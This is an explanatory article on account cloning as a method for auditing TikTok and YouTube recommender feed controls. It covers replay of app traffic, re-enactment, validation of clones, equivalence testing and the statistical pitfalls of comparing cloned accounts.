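# Account cloning in algorithmic audits: testing feed controls on duplicate accounts with the same history

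## Why is it hard to tell what a feed control does?

Account cloning is a technique for auditing recommender systems, the software that selects what each user of a platform such as TikTok or YouTube sees next. Researchers give several accounts the same viewing history, have each account act differently after a chosen point, and attribute later differences between the feeds to those actions. Cloning is a form of algorithmic auditing, in which outsiders who cannot inspect a system's code send it inputs and infer from the outputs how it works. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) introduced cloning on TikTok to test feed controls, the features that let users change what a platform recommends to them.

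Platforms are adding more of these controls. A TikTok user can press "Not interested" on a video, filter out videos by keyword, or refresh the feed so that it starts again as if the account were new. TikTok has also added settings that make more than ten broad topics appear more or less often, though it cautions that they "won't eliminate any topics entirely" (*More ways to discover new content and creators you love*, 2025). YouTube has "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" buttons, and lets users delete videos from their watch history. Bell reported in *Don't like your Facebook feed?* (October 2026) that Meta now wants Facebook users to tell it what they would rather see.

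TikTok's own descriptions leave it unclear what its "Not interested" button does. TikTok (2021) described the button as a way to skip future videos from the same creator or with the same audio, and Grover and Wang, two of the company's product heads, repeated that description when they announced the refresh option. In an undated introduction to its recommender, TikTok promises more broadly to limit how much of "this type of content" it recommends. Under the narrow description, someone who presses the button on a sports-betting clip would skip videos from that creator or with that audio but might still see other betting clips. Under the broader one, they should see fewer betting clips overall, though TikTok does not say by how much. Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which users complained that the button did not stop unwanted videos at all.

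### How a history becomes a feed

The For You page is TikTok's home screen, an endless sequence of short videos that the recommender picks for each user. According to TikTok, the system first retrieves a large pool of videos that have passed moderation. Machine-learning models then estimate how likely the user is to like, share, finish or skip each video, or mark it "Not interested", and the system combines these estimates into a single score. It sorts the videos by score, replaces some that are too similar to their neighbours (for instance, because they use the same sound), and applies further rules, such as one that adds videos by creators from the user's region.

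The estimates are based on what the user and other people have done before. If someone else engaged with the same two videos as this user and also with a third, the third becomes a better candidate. If this description is complete, pressing "Not interested" adds one more entry to a long record of views and skips, which shifts scores but doesn't necessarily remove anything outright.

Researchers sort the entries in that record into explicit and implicit signals. An explicit signal is a deliberate statement of preference, such as a like, a follow or a press of "Not interested". An implicit signal is behaviour from which the platform infers a preference, such as watching a video to the end or swiping past it after a second. Users can avoid giving explicit signals, but they can't look at the For You page without giving implicit ones. Boeker and Urman (2022) point out in *An Empirical Investigation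 of Personalization Factors on TikTok* that users can undo a like or a follow but cannot "unwatch" a video.

Studies disagree about how much each signal affects the feed. In data from summer 2021, Boeker and Urman found that following a creator changed the feed most. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, repeated much of that work in early 2025 and found that watching videos changed it most. They also found that TikTok's records for most of their accounts lacked the likes and follows made through the website, so the method may explain part of the disagreement.

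The user's record also depends on the recommender. When a user lingers on one betting clip, similar clips get higher scores. The next hundred videos then contain more of them, and each time the user lingers on one, that adds to the record too. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop, in which earlier recommendations produce the history that drives later ones. A small difference in behaviour, or in what the feed happened to contain on Monday, can therefore lead to a larger difference by Friday.

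### One user, before and after

Suppose a user, Ines, lingered on betting clips during a football tournament and now wants to stop seeing them. She counts 100 videos on her For You page and finds that 15 concern betting. For a week she presses "Not interested" on every betting clip she sees. Then she counts again and finds 9 in 100. Her on-topic share, the fraction of recommended items that belong to the topic under test, has fallen from 15 percent to 9 percent, so the button seems to have worked.

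Chance alone could explain the difference. If every video in both weeks had the same independent 12 percent chance of being about betting, the number of betting videos per 100 would still differ by six or more between the weeks over a fifth of the time. Real feeds contain a lot of this variation. Boeker and Urman ran pairs of identical accounts that scrolled at the same time and did nothing else, and between 66 and 70 percent of the posts differed within a pair. When Mosnar and colleagues ran two identical bots side by side, the hashtags of the two feeds overlapped by only 10 percent on average, compared with about 20 percent among the videos within a single account's feed.

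Some of this variety is deliberate, because a recommender has to try new subjects on a user as well as serve known favourites. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) examined that balance in viewing records donated by 347 TikTok users. Only 30 to 50 percent of the first thousand videos matched interests that the system could have inferred from earlier behaviour. Much of what Ines sees may therefore have little to do with anything she did, including her presses.

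The tournament also ended during the week she used the control, so creators posted fewer betting clips and the recommender had fewer to show. Mosnar and colleagues warn that audits started only a few days apart can reach different findings because the popular content has changed. In an extreme case from their own work, the 2021 bots had looked for videos about that summer's European football championship, but by 2025 the bots would have found hardly any.

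The recommender changes too. Boeker and Urman noticed that the differences between paired feeds dropped abruptly around weekends, and guessed that TikTok was releasing new software. Fortune (2026) reported a larger change in January, when it wrote that TikTok's new American joint venture would retrain the recommendation algorithms on US data. A user who compared her feed before and after such a retraining would be comparing the output of two different systems.

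Besides pressing the button, Ines probably swiped past some betting clips because she was tired of them, and stayed longer on whatever came next. Kaplan and colleagues found that skipping lowers the share of on-topic videos even when an account never uses the button. Her counting also affected the feed, because she had to scroll through 100 videos to do it. They point out that measuring a feed by skipping through it reduces how much of the topic the account sees afterwards, while watching the videos increases it.

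Finally, she chose when to use the control. People use a feed control when an unwanted topic annoys them most, which tends to be when its share of the feed is unusually high. A share that is high partly by chance will usually be lower at the next count, whatever the user does.

If Ines's count of betting clips had stayed at 15, that would have proved just as little, because a cup final in the second week could have raised the supply of these clips and hidden a real effect of the button. The button also appears only after a long press on the video or inside the "Share" menu, so Ines has to stay on the unwanted clip while she finds it, and the recommender might register those seconds as interest.

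### Two users, side by side

Ines could compare herself with a friend, Paul, who also watched betting clips during the tournament but has never pressed "Not interested". If they count their videos on the same evenings, the end of the tournament and any software release affect both alike. That removes two of the difficulties but adds a new one, because Paul differs from Ines in other ways. He has had his account for longer, follows different creators, lives in another country and finishes the clips that Ines abandons. Any of these differences could explain why his feed contains more betting than hers.

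Studying more ordinary users does not solve the problem. As Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) explain in *Auditing Algorithms*, a researcher who only observes what users normally do has not manipulated anything or assigned anyone at random, so a difference between groups can have many causes. Users who press a feed control are unlikely to be typical. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) surveyed 300 American adults who use YouTube and found that 44 percent did not know that YouTube had a "Not interested" button. Those who know about the button and use it may well differ from other users in how they watch and skip videos.

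A researcher can randomly assign some users a working button so that the groups are alike at the start, but users still choose what they do afterwards. Liu and colleagues raise this problem about a 2022 experiment by Ricks and McCrosky. Its volunteers could reject a video and then watch others much like it, or press YouTube's own buttons as well as the one being tested.

### The missing comparison

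Ines would need to see her own account over the same week without the presses. That is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if one thing had been different and everything before it the same. She cannot observe it because she did press. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, a name that comes from Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). *Problem of causal inference*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of Joyce, a patient who receives the standard treatment and lives another four years. With a new surgery, she would have died after one year, but nobody can learn that from watching her live those four years.

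Medicine cannot duplicate a patient like Joyce, but researchers can come close to duplicating an account, because a recommender uses only what the platform has recorded about it, and they can give two accounts nearly the same record. This requires accounts that they control completely, called sock-puppet accounts. Researchers run these accounts, usually with software, to act as users and record how the platform responds. Sandvig and colleagues adapted the idea from older studies of discrimination, in which testers posed as tenants or job applicants to see how landlords and employers treated them. The online version uses programs instead of human testers. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of how TikTok advertises to minors, contrasts this approach with crowdsourced audits, which rely on human participants.

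Sock puppets do only what their instructions prescribe. They don't get bored or swipe faster because it is late. Morosini and colleagues see the researcher's control over the accounts as the method's strength and the flat, predictable behaviour that results as its weakness.

The simplest way to make two sock puppets alike is to start both with no history. Boeker and Urman did this with pairs of new accounts, one of which liked, followed or lingered while the other only scrolled. A test of "Not interested" needs accounts that are alike but already have a feed full of the unwanted topic, because a new account has no interest for the button to undo. Cloning produces such accounts by giving them the same recorded history, so that the recommender has the same behaviour to learn from. If one clone then presses the button and another does not, over the same days, the feed of each gives an estimate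 of what the other would have been shown if it had done the opposite.

The substitution is approximate. Because the feed is so random, Kaplan and colleagues expect two clones to receive a similar degree and kind of personalization, but not the same videos. Researchers therefore compare the share of on-topic videos among hundreds and repeat the whole experiment with new accounts. Each complete execution is called a run.

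### The layout of a cloning experiment

An experiment begins with one account that builds up a history of interest in a chosen topic. In the TikTok study, this account went through 200 videos on the For You page, watching those on the topic to the end and skipping the rest. The researchers then copied the record of those 200 videos to several new accounts, the clones. The starting state is the history that all the clones share when their instructions begin to differ. Each arm is a group of clones that follow the same instructions.

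An account that does not press the button must still watch or skip each betting clip that appears, and either action sends the feed a signal. A full test therefore has one arm that watches the clips and another that skips them, both without pressing the button. It also includes a baseline account that has never shown interest in betting, to measure how much betting content appears anyway.

| Account | Before the separation | After the separation |
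|---|---|---|
| Clones, arm 1 | Shared history: watched betting clips, skipped the rest | Watch each betting clip, then press "Not interested" |
| Clones, arm 2 | The same shared history | Skip every video |
| Clones, arm 3 | The same shared history | Go on watching betting clips |
| Baseline account | Skipped every video | Skips every video |

All the accounts run at the same time, so a tournament or a software release affects all of them. The gap between arms 1 and 3 shows the effect of pressing the button when the account watches the clips either way. The gap between arms 1 and 2 compares two ways of turning a topic down. Kaplan and colleagues used the first two arms in all fifteen of their main runs and added the third in a smaller test on cooking videos. The baseline matters most for common topics such as cooking, which made up 8.5 percent of the feed for an account that had never watched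 a cooking video. Even a button that completely erased the interest would therefore not bring the share down to zero.

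## How is an account cloned, and how is the copy checked?

Researchers can give several accounts the same history in two ways. In replay, they send the platform copies of an original account's activity records, and the new accounts acquire its history without viewing anything. In re-enactment, each account watches the same sequence of videos. Kaplan and colleagues developed replay for TikTok's mobile app, while the researchers who ran shared-history experiments on YouTube used re-enactment.

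### Replay: copying the activity records

When a user watches or skips a video, the TikTok app sends messages about it to TikTok's servers. If a second account sends matching messages, it should end up with the same history.

The researchers first ran the original account in the real TikTok app on an emulated phone, a program that imitates an Android device, and recorded the messages that the app exchanged with the servers. These messages identified every video in the feed and included the app's reports of what the account did with it. The researchers could instead have found each video's address by pressing "Share", but TikTok might have counted that as a sign of interest.

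The researchers then rewrote the messages to appear to come from a new account, because sending unaltered copies would only have reported the original account's viewing a second time. Some messages were in ordinary text formats. Others were encoded or compressed, and the researchers had to work out those formats from the app's code before they could write valid messages.

The researchers also had to obtain a new signature for each rewritten message. A signature is a code that the app computes from the message's full content. TikTok's server repeats the computation and rejects the message if the results differ, so any change to a message invalidates its old signature.

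Finally, they sent the signed messages to TikTok. TikTok then had a record of the clone going through the original's 200 videos, although none of them had played on the clone's phone.

One recording can be used for many clones. On 17 March 2025, Kaplan and colleagues recorded one original account for each of their three topics. They used clones of each original in five runs, 10 to 36 days later, with four clones per run and 20 per original in total. The history was several weeks old by the last runs, but it was equally old for every clone within a run, so its age cannot explain a difference between them.

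The researchers also kept the accounts alike in other ways. Before creating an account, they wiped the app's data and reset the emulated phone's advertising identifier to prevent carry-over from earlier runs. During sign-up, they skipped the question about interests and refused the app access to the phone's contacts.

### Re-enactment: watching the same list

Re-enactment doesn't require knowledge of the messages an app sends. Researchers make a list of videos and have software open each one on several accounts. Because the software actually plays the videos, the platform generates its usual records.

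*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) took its video lists from the browsing logs of a panel of American desktop users. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from one person's log. One bot then continued with that person's list, while the other three chose among YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules. The researchers describe the shared phase as equivalent to making several copies of one account. This method let them copy real people using only their logs. Replay, by contrast, needs the app's own messages, which Kaplan and colleagues captured from phones they controlled.

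Liu and colleagues balanced their arms by giving each one the same set of watch histories. For each topic they drew five lists of 40 videos and assigned each list to one account in every arm. Accounts within an arm had different histories, so the result did not depend on a single list. With seven arms, this took 35 accounts per topic, all running at the same time.

The main drawback of cloning is the viewing time it requires. The accounts in that study watched each video for up to 30 minutes, so a history of 40 videos could take 20 hours. Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran 1,304 sequences of 120 videos in their first experiment and estimate the total viewing at about 641,000 minutes, or 445 days, spread over many bots. That total is after they halved the time the real person had spent on each video and capped it at 10 minutes. They also shortened the pauses between videos. These changes compressed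 several months of a person's viewing into two or three days, and they cannot rule out that YouTube would have responded differently to the original pace.

The lists also left out other behaviour, such as subscribing to channels. To see whether that mattered, the researchers repeated the experiment for the 17 heaviest viewers of far-right videos, with bots that also subscribed to the three channels each person visited most. The results were very similar.

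TikTok videos are shorter, but building a history by watching them still takes days when the experiment requires many sessions. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), each account searched for its topic, watched 25 of the videos it found, waited a day and then used the For You page for another 15 days. The accounts were not clones because, although they followed the same instructions, each picked its videos from its own search results instead of a shared list.

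Re-enactment also has a problem particular to TikTok. An account cannot choose which video comes next on the For You page, so two accounts cannot watch the same sequence there. Bots can open chosen videos in other ways, as in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026), where they searched for political channels and played videos from the channels' profile pages. But this leaves a record of someone seeking out channels rather than watching what the feed offered. Replay avoids the problem because the copied messages describe viewing in the feed.

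### Reusing accounts after clearing their history

Both methods need accounts without a history. Kaplan and colleagues created six for each of their fifteen main runs, 90 in all. Several teams studying YouTube instead reused their accounts, clearing each account's history after a run.

In *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021) tested whether deleting an account's history removed its effects before relying on this method. For a few topics, they watched five videos by hand, deleted the history with Google's reset button, and compared the homepage, recommendations and search results before and after. They found no carry-over from the deleted history. But their bots later watched up to 80 videos per run, for up to 30 minutes each, and a history that long might leave traces that five videos do not.

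The check by Hosseinmardi and colleagues was more demanding because they reused more than 150 accounts across full experiments. The first measurements after clearing showed no sign of the topics an account had watched before. Liu and colleagues cleared button presses as well as views, since a leftover "Not interested" could have weakened the interest signal for the same topic in the next run.

A clean homepage shows that the old topic is no longer prominent, but the platform may still retain some of what it inferred. Small leftovers distort the comparison most when they differ systematically between arms, for instance if all the accounts in one arm had rejected a topic in the previous run. Researchers can guard against this by randomly assigning accounts to arms for each run. The YouTube audit *Empire Amplifier* (2026) avoided the risk by using each sock puppet only once.

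| Method | What the platform receives | Main cost | Viewing time per clone | Main weakness of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on new accounts (Kaplan and colleagues) | Copied records of viewing in the feed | Working out the app's messages, possibly again after an update | None | Omits searches and anything else that researchers cannot copy |
| Re-enactment on cleared accounts (Liu and colleagues) | Records of real viewing | Running many accounts for hours | Up to 20 hours for 40 videos | Traces of earlier runs may remain |
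| Re-enactment of real people's logs on cleared accounts (Hosseinmardi and colleagues) | Records of real viewing, at a faster pace | The same, plus access to the logs | About 8 hours for 120 videos | Shortened watch times, and traces may remain |

Replay is faster once it works, and on TikTok it is the only one of the two methods that reproduces a history of feed viewing. Re-enactment is easier to set up and can include any action that software can perform on the page.

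### What has to match

Replay on TikTok copied the watches and skips from the original's 200 feed videos. In the main experiment, each topic original had first established its interest by searching for its topic and watching 25 videos from the search results. The clones received neither the searches nor those views, because the method could copy only activity in the feed.

The omission may be substantial, because searching seems to be a strong signal. In a pilot, Yan and Wu had accounts passively watch a large number of partisan election videos, but the accounts' feeds did not become clearly political. When the accounts also searched for partisan channels by name, 17 of 20 ended up with the intended leaning. A cooking feed may be easier to produce than a political one, since an account in Kaplan and colleagues' validation test developed a cooking feed by only watching the cooking videos it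 was shown.

The study's figures are consistent with some loss. Cooking videos made up 44.5 percent of the original's feed while its history was being built. In a later test, they made up 30.5 percent of the feed for clones that kept watching them. The missing searches could explain part of this gap, but so could a change in the supply of cooking videos or in the recommender between the two dates.

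For a fair comparison between arms, the clones must match one another, but they don't have to match the original account. If every clone lacks the same 25 videos, the arms still start from the same point, and the missing history cannot explain a later difference between them. This shared loss matters only if the results are supposed to describe the original account.

Suppose an original account has an on-topic share of 30 percent and its four clones all have 20 percent. An auditor can compare the clones fairly, but the results describe an account with a weaker interest in the topic than the original's. If the clones instead have 15, 25, 35 and 45 percent, their average equals the original's share, but comparing the first with the last would be misleading because they already differed before the auditor used any feed controls.

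The original account in the TikTok study was itself a sock puppet, and nobody needed to know what would have happened to it, so it mattered more that the clones matched each other than that they matched the original. Hosseinmardi and colleagues wanted to draw conclusions about real viewers, so they also needed the clones to match the originals.

### The validation test

TikTok accepted the replayed messages, but its recommender might not have used them. Researchers can inspect the platform's own records, as Mosnar and colleagues did with data obtained under European privacy law, but those records don't show how much they affect the feed. Kaplan and colleagues therefore tested the feeds directly before starting the main experiment.

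They created an original account that watched cooking videos on the For You page and skipped everything else. It did no searching, so replay would omit nothing from its history. They cloned it four times and added three baseline accounts with no history. For each of the eight accounts, they looked up the next 200 videos that TikTok would recommend and counted the cooking videos.

The researchers recorded each feed without scrolling, because scrolling would have changed it. The app normally requests a few videos at a time from the server and separately sends reports of what the user does with them. The researchers repeated the video requests without sending any reports of watching or skipping, which gave them a snapshot of each feed at one moment.

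All four clones had far more cooking videos than the baselines. They were not statistically distinguishable from one another or from the original. The gap between the clones and the baselines is strong evidence that replay works, because the clones had watched nothing and differed from the baselines only in their replayed history.

The test covered one topic and one original account. The originals in the main experiment had searched first, so for those accounts the test supports the claim that clones resemble one another but does not show how closely they resembled their original.

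Yan and Wu also collected recommendations without triggering views, but they used them to check that each account's training had worked. They gathered about 60 videos per account and accepted the account if more than 35 percent were political and the intended side outnumbered the other. Four of the 17 accepted accounts had needed one or two extra days of training. Under this rule, an account with 36 percent political videos and another with 70 percent could both have passed. Clones need a stricter check because the experiment depends on their being alike.

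Researchers can also check the accounts' starting state within the experiment. Liu and colleagues recorded every account's top ten homepage recommendations after the shared viewing and before any arm used a control. All seven arms had watched the same lists, so their on-topic shares should have been about equal. For the alt-right topic, the shares ranged from 12 to 28 percent, but each was based on only about 50 recommendations. If the true share had been 20 percent in every arm, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 15 points between the highest and lowest of the seven. The results are therefore consistent with arms that started out equal or differed moderately.

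### Reading the intervals

Kaplan and colleagues drew a 99 percent Agresti-Coull confidence interval, a range of true values compatible with the data, around each account's share of cooking videos. The textbook formula for such an interval works badly when the share is close to zero, as it may be for a baseline account. If none of a baseline account's 200 videos were about cooking, the textbook interval would run from 0 to 0, which wrongly rules out any true share above zero.

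The Agresti-Coull method corrects this by adding a few imaginary observations, half on-topic and half off-topic, before applying the formula. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) describes the version for the 95 percent confidence level, which adds two of each. In *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals*, Kahouadji (2025) compared different numbers of added observations across samples of up to 1,000 and found that adding six in total works best at the 99 percent level.

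Adding three imaginary on-topic videos and three imaginary off-topic ones to each sample gives a baseline with no cooking videos in 200 an interval of 0 to about 3.6 percent for its share of cooking videos. A clone with 60 cooking videos in 200 gets an interval of about 22 to 39 percent. These ranges are far apart, so 200 videos are plenty to tell such a clone from such a baseline.

### Why "not distinguishable" is weaker than "equivalent"

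The same 200 videos are much less informative about whether a clone matches its original. Assume that both accounts have a true on-topic share of 30 percent and that each video is an independent draw. The standard error of the difference between their observed shares, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 200) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points.

Multiplying the standard error by 2.58, the factor for 99 percent confidence, gives a margin of about 12 percentage points. If the original's feed contained 60 cooking videos, a clone with anywhere from 40 to 80 would still count as indistinguishable from it. If the clone's true share were 22 percent instead of 30, a test at this level would miss the difference more than three-quarters of the time.

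Judging by eye whether two intervals overlap is even more lenient. In this example, the two accounts' intervals would overlap unless their shares differed by more than 15 points. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for researchers, lists as a common error the belief that overlapping intervals show that two groups are the same.

The 99 percent level also makes the check on clones easier to pass, because it allows a margin of 12 points, where the 95 percent level would allow 9. A strict level is useful when researchers test whether a button works, since it protects them against mistaking chance for an effect. In a check on clones, however, they hope to find no difference, so a strict level makes the result they want more likely.

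The real margin is probably wider than 12 points, because the formula assumes independent draws and the videos in a feed are not independent. If cooking videos arrive in clusters, 200 videos provide less information than 200 independent draws would.

Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, illustrates the general point with two invented scenarios comparing the heart rates of deer while walking and during the rut. An ordinary test finds no significant difference in either. In the first, the data are precise enough to rule out a difference of 10 beats per minute or more, which Halsey takes as the smallest that would matter. In the second, the difference could still be larger than that, so the only correct conclusion is that more data are needed. A reader cannot tell from "not significant" alone which scenario applies, yet Halsey reports that around half of research papers treat such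 a result as showing no effect.

### What an equivalence test would require

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the accounts differ by enough to matter, and checks whether the data rule that out. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, argues that researchers should call an effect negligible only after running a test of this kind or using a confidence interval for the same purpose.

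The researchers must first decide how large a difference between clones would matter, and they should do so before seeing the data. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, stress that no universal rule exists and that the choice depends on what people will do with the result. By convention, drug regulators count a drug as equivalent to a reference drug if the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Auditors have no such convention for clones, so a sensible choice would depend on the effect they hope to measure. If they expect a button to lower the on-topic share by 10 points, clones that differ by 8 points at the start would be useless, while a difference of less than 5 points might be tolerable.

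The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests, which *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains for psychologists. With a limit of 5 points, one test checks whether the data rule out that the clone's share is at least 5 points higher than the original's, and the other checks whether they rule out that it is at least 5 points lower. The accounts count as equivalent only if the data rule out both. At the usual 5 percent level, this is the same as checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5 points.

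With 200 videos per account and a share of 30 percent, that interval extends about 7.5 points in each direction. Even if the original and the clone each showed exactly 60 cooking videos, the interval would run from −7.5 to +7.5 and the test would fail. Combining the four clones into one group would narrow it to about 6 points in each direction, because the original would still contribute 200 videos. At that share, a validation test of this size could not have established equivalence within 5 points.

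Two accounts could meet a limit of 10 points, but only if their observed shares were within about 2.5 points of each other. Even with identical true shares, that would happen only about 40 percent of the time.

*A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (2024) gives a formula for the sample that an equivalence trial needs. Applied to clones, it is

N = 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) / δ)² × p × (1 − p),

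where N is the number of videos per account, δ is the largest tolerable difference and p is the expected on-topic share. The values of z are 1.96 for the usual 5 percent level and 0.84 for an 80 percent chance of success. With a limit of 5 points and a share of 30 percent, N comes to about 1,320 videos. A stricter calculation, which requires both one-sided tests to succeed, gives about 1,440. Halving the limit would quadruple either number.

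Fetching that many videos from each account is possible in principle, but it increases the load on the platform. Kaplan and colleagues chose phases of 200 videos partly to avoid overwhelming TikTok's servers.

Researchers who did not set a limit in advance can still report which differences they can rule out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), an evaluation of AI systems that grade text, did this for its non-significant results. It calls such figures "exclusion bounds" and does not use them to declare equivalence. In the example with 60 cooking videos in each feed, the researchers could say that they had ruled out differences of more than about 7.5 points. That is more informative than "not distinguishable" because readers can compare it with the size of the effect under study.

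The opposite can happen with a very large sample. With tens of thousands of videos per account, a test might detect a one-point difference between two clones and also show that it is well within the limit. Such clones would be usable because, as Tomek and colleagues explain, a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter.

Collecting more videos from the same few accounts gives a more precise estimate of how alike those accounts are, but not of how reliably the method produces similar clones. If replay sometimes transfers a history completely and sometimes loses part of it, the shares will vary from clone to clone, and measuring that variation requires more clones. A full equivalence study would therefore use several originals per topic, make several clones of each, and treat the account rather than the video as the unit of analysis. It would set a tight limit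 on differences among the clones, since every comparison between arms depends on their similarity, and could allow a looser limit on differences between the clones and their original.

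## What does a difference between clones prove?

If clones share a starting state, their history cannot explain a later difference between their feeds. An auditor still has to establish which of the clones' later actions caused the difference, and whether chance could have produced it. A small test that Kaplan and colleagues ran before their main experiment illustrates both problems. They ran six clones of an account interested in cooking through 200 videos each. Cooking videos made up 30.5 percent of the feed for the two clones that kept watching them, 16 percent for the two that skipped everything, and 4.75 percent for the two that watched each cooking video and then pressed "Not interested".

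### What the comparison estimates

Let h stand for the shared history, and a and b for two rules of behaviour, such as "skip every video" and "watch each cooking video, then press the button". Let Y be an account's on-topic share over a fixed stretch of its feed after the separation, here 200 videos. A comparison between clones estimates

Δₕ(a, b) = E[Y | h, a] − E[Y | h, b].

The term E[Y | h, a] is the average on-topic share that accounts with history h would see if they followed rule a. It is an average because the share varies even between clones that follow the same rule. Each clone supplies one draw of Y. With pressing as rule a and skipping as rule b, the estimate of Δ from the cooking test is 4.75 − 16 = −11.25 percentage points.

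Morosini and colleagues define a quantity of the same form for a different purpose. Their "policy-conditional signal response" is

Δ_π(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π],

where π is a fixed rule of behaviour, and s₁ and s₀ are two values of something the platform can see or infer about the user, such as an age of 25 or 55. They hold behaviour constant and measure how the platform reacts to who the user appears to be. Cloning holds the profile and the past constant and measures how the platform reacts to what the user does. Neither quantity can stand in for the other, since a platform could ignore age entirely and still respond strongly to a button.

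The letters a and b stand for rules because each clone's actions depend on what it sees, and the clones' feeds diverge after their first different action. When one clone presses the button on a cooking video, the recommender may send it fewer cooking videos, leaving it fewer to watch or reject. In the cooking test, the two watching clones saw 122 cooking videos between them, and the two skipping clones saw 64. The two pressing clones saw 19, so they pressed the button only nine or ten times each.

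Dividing the drop in cooking videos by the number of presses would not give the effect of one press. The early presses reduced the number of later ones, and they also meant that the account watched far fewer cooking videos to the end. Some of the drop comes from the presses themselves and some from this feedback. The combined effect is the useful one for someone like Ines, who wants to know what her feed will look like if she keeps rejecting betting clips.

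Researchers could isolate the effect of a single press of a feed control by having two clones behave identically except for that press, then fetching the next 200 recommendations for each without scrolling, as Kaplan and colleagues did in their validation test. They would need many such pairs, because the effect of one press is probably small compared with the randomness of the feed.

The estimate also depends on when researchers measure Y. The figure of 4.75 percent covers all 200 videos, including those shown before the first press could have had any effect, so the share at the end may have been lower. Liu and colleagues recorded YouTube's recommendations after each account had applied its control 40 times. A control that works slowly but thoroughly would look more effective by their measure than by an average over the whole period.

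The comparison also measures exposure in videos rather than minutes. The skipping accounts on TikTok spent between 0.2 and 2 seconds on each video, so their 200 videos took about four minutes. An account that watches cooking videos to the end takes much longer to get through 200. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the feeds would differ after an hour of use under each rule, when the two accounts would have seen very different numbers of videos.

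### Watching and pressing at the same time

Kaplan and colleagues describe the pressing accounts as giving an explicit signal and the skipping accounts as giving an implicit one. But the pressing accounts gave both kinds, because they watched each video on the topic before rejecting it. The two arms therefore differed in two actions at once. Separating the actions takes four combinations, of which the cooking test included three:

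| | No press | Press "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Watch videos on the topic | 30.5 percent | 4.75 percent |
| Skip videos on the topic | 16 percent | Not tested |

The top row isolates the button for an account that watches the videos either way. Pressing lowered the on-topic share by 25.75 points. The left column isolates watching for an account that never presses, and there watching raised the share by 14.5 points. The comparison between pressing and skipping runs diagonally across the table and combines these two effects:

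4.75 − 16 = (4.75 − 30.5) + (30.5 − 16) = −25.75 + 14.5 = −11.25.

The button had to counteract the interest that the account had just shown by watching. Taking 11.25 points as the button's effect would miss more than half of its effect on an account that watches.

In the fifteen main runs, accounts either watched videos on a topic and pressed the button, or skipped them without pressing it. These runs can show whether watching and pressing reduces a topic more than skipping does, but not how much of that difference the button causes. Even if an account had seen equally few videos on the topic under both rules, the button might have had a large effect that the watching partly cancelled.

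Ines needs a different comparison for each question she might have. If she has already watched a betting clip to the end, the top row shows what she gains by also pressing the button. If she is deciding whether to swipe past clips or to stay and reject them, the diagonal is a fair comparison of her two options. If she always swipes away quickly and wonders whether to press the button as well, she needs the bottom row, which is missing a cell.

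The value in that cell cannot be calculated from the other cells. If pressing lowered the share by the same 25.75 points for an account that skips, the share would fall from 16 percent to −9.75 percent, which is impossible. If pressing lowered it by the same proportion, the result would be about 2.5 percent. The recommender might also react less to a press on a video that the user barely saw, which would leave the share closer to 16 percent.

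On YouTube, Liu and colleagues tested something close to the bottom row of the table. They used one group of accounts to press "Not interested" on a homepage recommendation without opening the video, and only refreshed the page on a control group. Users can reject videos in YouTube's homepage grid before playing them, whereas TikTok starts each video at once.

A full test on TikTok would run clones in all four cells at the same time. Accounts that skip a video and press the button have to stay on it long enough to open the menu, so accounts that only skip should wait equally long. Otherwise the effect of the button would again be mixed with the effect of an extra second or two of viewing. With all four cells, researchers could also measure the interaction, which is how much the button's effect depends on whether the user watches first.

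### Testing the gap against chance

To test whether the gap between 16 and 4.75 percent could be due to chance, Kaplan and colleagues added the two accounts in each arm together and used a two-proportion z-test. Each arm then has 400 videos, of which 64 and 19 were about cooking. Together that makes 83 in 800, or 10.375 percent. If both arms had this same underlying share, the standard error of the difference would be

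√(0.10375 × 0.89625 × (1/400 + 1/400)) = 0.0216.

The observed difference of 0.1125 is about 5.2 times its standard error, far above the z of 2.58 that the researchers' 99 percent level requires.

This calculation treats the 800 videos as independent pieces of evidence, but the researchers assigned the rules to accounts, and the comparison involves only four accounts. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments*, a guide for animal research, defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity to which researchers can independently assign a treatment, and the observational unit as the smallest entity they measure. In this audit, the experimental unit is the account and the observational unit is the video. The sample size is the number of experimental units, so it is four here.

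Pseudoreplication is the error of analysing measurements from the same unit as if they came from separate units. It is common in laboratory science. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) surveyed experiments in which scientists treated parent animals and measured the offspring. It found pseudoreplication in 46 percent of these studies and correct replication in only 22 percent. The rest gave too little information to judge.

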